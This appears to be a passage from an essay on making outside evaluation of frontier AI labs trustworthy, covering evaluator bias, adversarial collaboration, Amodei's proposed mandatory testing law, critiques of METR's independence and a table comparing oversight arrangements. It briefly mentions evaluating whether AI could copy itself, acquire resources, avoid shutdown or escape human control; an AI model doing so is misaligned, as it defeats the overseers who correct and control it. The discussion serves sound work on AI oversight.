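When two labs' figures differ by 20 points, the reader can work out the true figure. When they agree, the reader is as uncertain as with one lab, although most people find agreement reassuring. A reader who accepts the reported figure whenever the labs agree will be off by an average of 5 points across all cases if the labs' biases are independent, and by 8 if there is an 80% chance that both lean the same way. With a single lab, the average error is 10 points.

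Adversarial collaboration can be used without knowing anyone's bias. Two researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral referee, and write down beforehand what each expects and which result would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to years of hostile replies in journals. An outsider may be unable to tell what a lab wants, but can easily find two people who have publicly disagreed about how dangerous its model is. Each will look for ways the design favours the other, so the study gets checked for slant in both directions, which advance registration alone does not ensure.

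The method does not always bring people closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 forecasters and experts. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The method would better suit a narrower dispute, such as whether Mythos Preview found flaws that earlier models would have missed.

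A lab can also choose a weak opponent, or refuse to provide the model after seeing the study design. The opponents should therefore choose each other, and before they start, the lab should commit to providing the model.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

The weakness of all the voluntary arrangements is that the lab can leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself without human control, and slower development at the frontier. ABC News quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access".

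This goes further than the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would not have required evaluators to have a licence. It would also bind the company's competitors, so readers can interpret it, like the company's warnings, as a sacrifice or as an attempt to protect Anthropic's market position through regulation.

The Gujarat experiment is a reason to doubt that licensing would be enough. The state certified its auditors, but they still filed many false readings because the plants chose and paid them. A law on AI testing would need to settle who assigns an evaluator to a lab, who pays, and who repeats some of the tests.

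SE Gyges had already objected to Amodei's voluntary pledge in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab employees, as METR itself has disclosed. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. A law could fix that and fund more staff. The friendships would be harder to address, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked or lived among the people who build them.

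Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. But a 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Evaluators embedded in an AI lab may become more alarmed if they work among people who expect a catastrophe, or less alarmed if they work among confident engineers.

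Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements, but an AI evaluator may have to rely on judgement that outsiders cannot see.

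I think her objection counts most against a pass-or-fail audit of loss-of-control risk.

Current evaluation methods need improvement, but that is a weak reason to delay giving evaluators access, since they can hardly develop better methods without seeing how labs train and monitor their models. The need for improvement also makes heavy redaction more harmful, because other researchers cannot improve a method if they never see the evidence behind it.

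Until a law exists, a lab that withdraws would mainly damage its reputation. Amodei believes this kind of pressure is strong, because recruits ask other companies to match whatever attracted them to Anthropic. OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic's pledge, but then offered narrower access than its chief executive had promised.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Does it work in either direction? | Does it need a regulator? | Can the lab withdraw? |
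|---|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses and pays the evaluator | No | No | Yes |
| Fund pooled by several labs | Partly, since the labs may share a preference | No | Yes, by ending its contributions or refusing access |
| Joint funding by sponsors with different interests | Yes, if neither sponsor controls the studies | No, though a government agency may be one of the sponsors | Yes |
| Random assignment, common pool and repeat checks | Yes, if the checks penalise errors both ways | Yes, in the form tested in Gujarat | Not legally, if audits are compulsory |
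| Evaluator that refuses lab payment | Mostly, though its donors may have a preference | No | Yes, by ending access |
| Government institute with voluntary access | Partly, since governments have preferences too | No, but it needs public money | Yes |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Yes, for models the public can use | No, but it needs a law or a binding promise | Only if the protection is voluntary |
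| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Partly, since the lab chooses them and can redact evidence | No | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators required by law | Yes, if the lab does not choose them | Yes | No |
| Two experts with opposed biases | Yes, but much less well if readers do not know the biases | No | Yes, if they need its access |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes | No | Yes, unless it has committed to access in advance |
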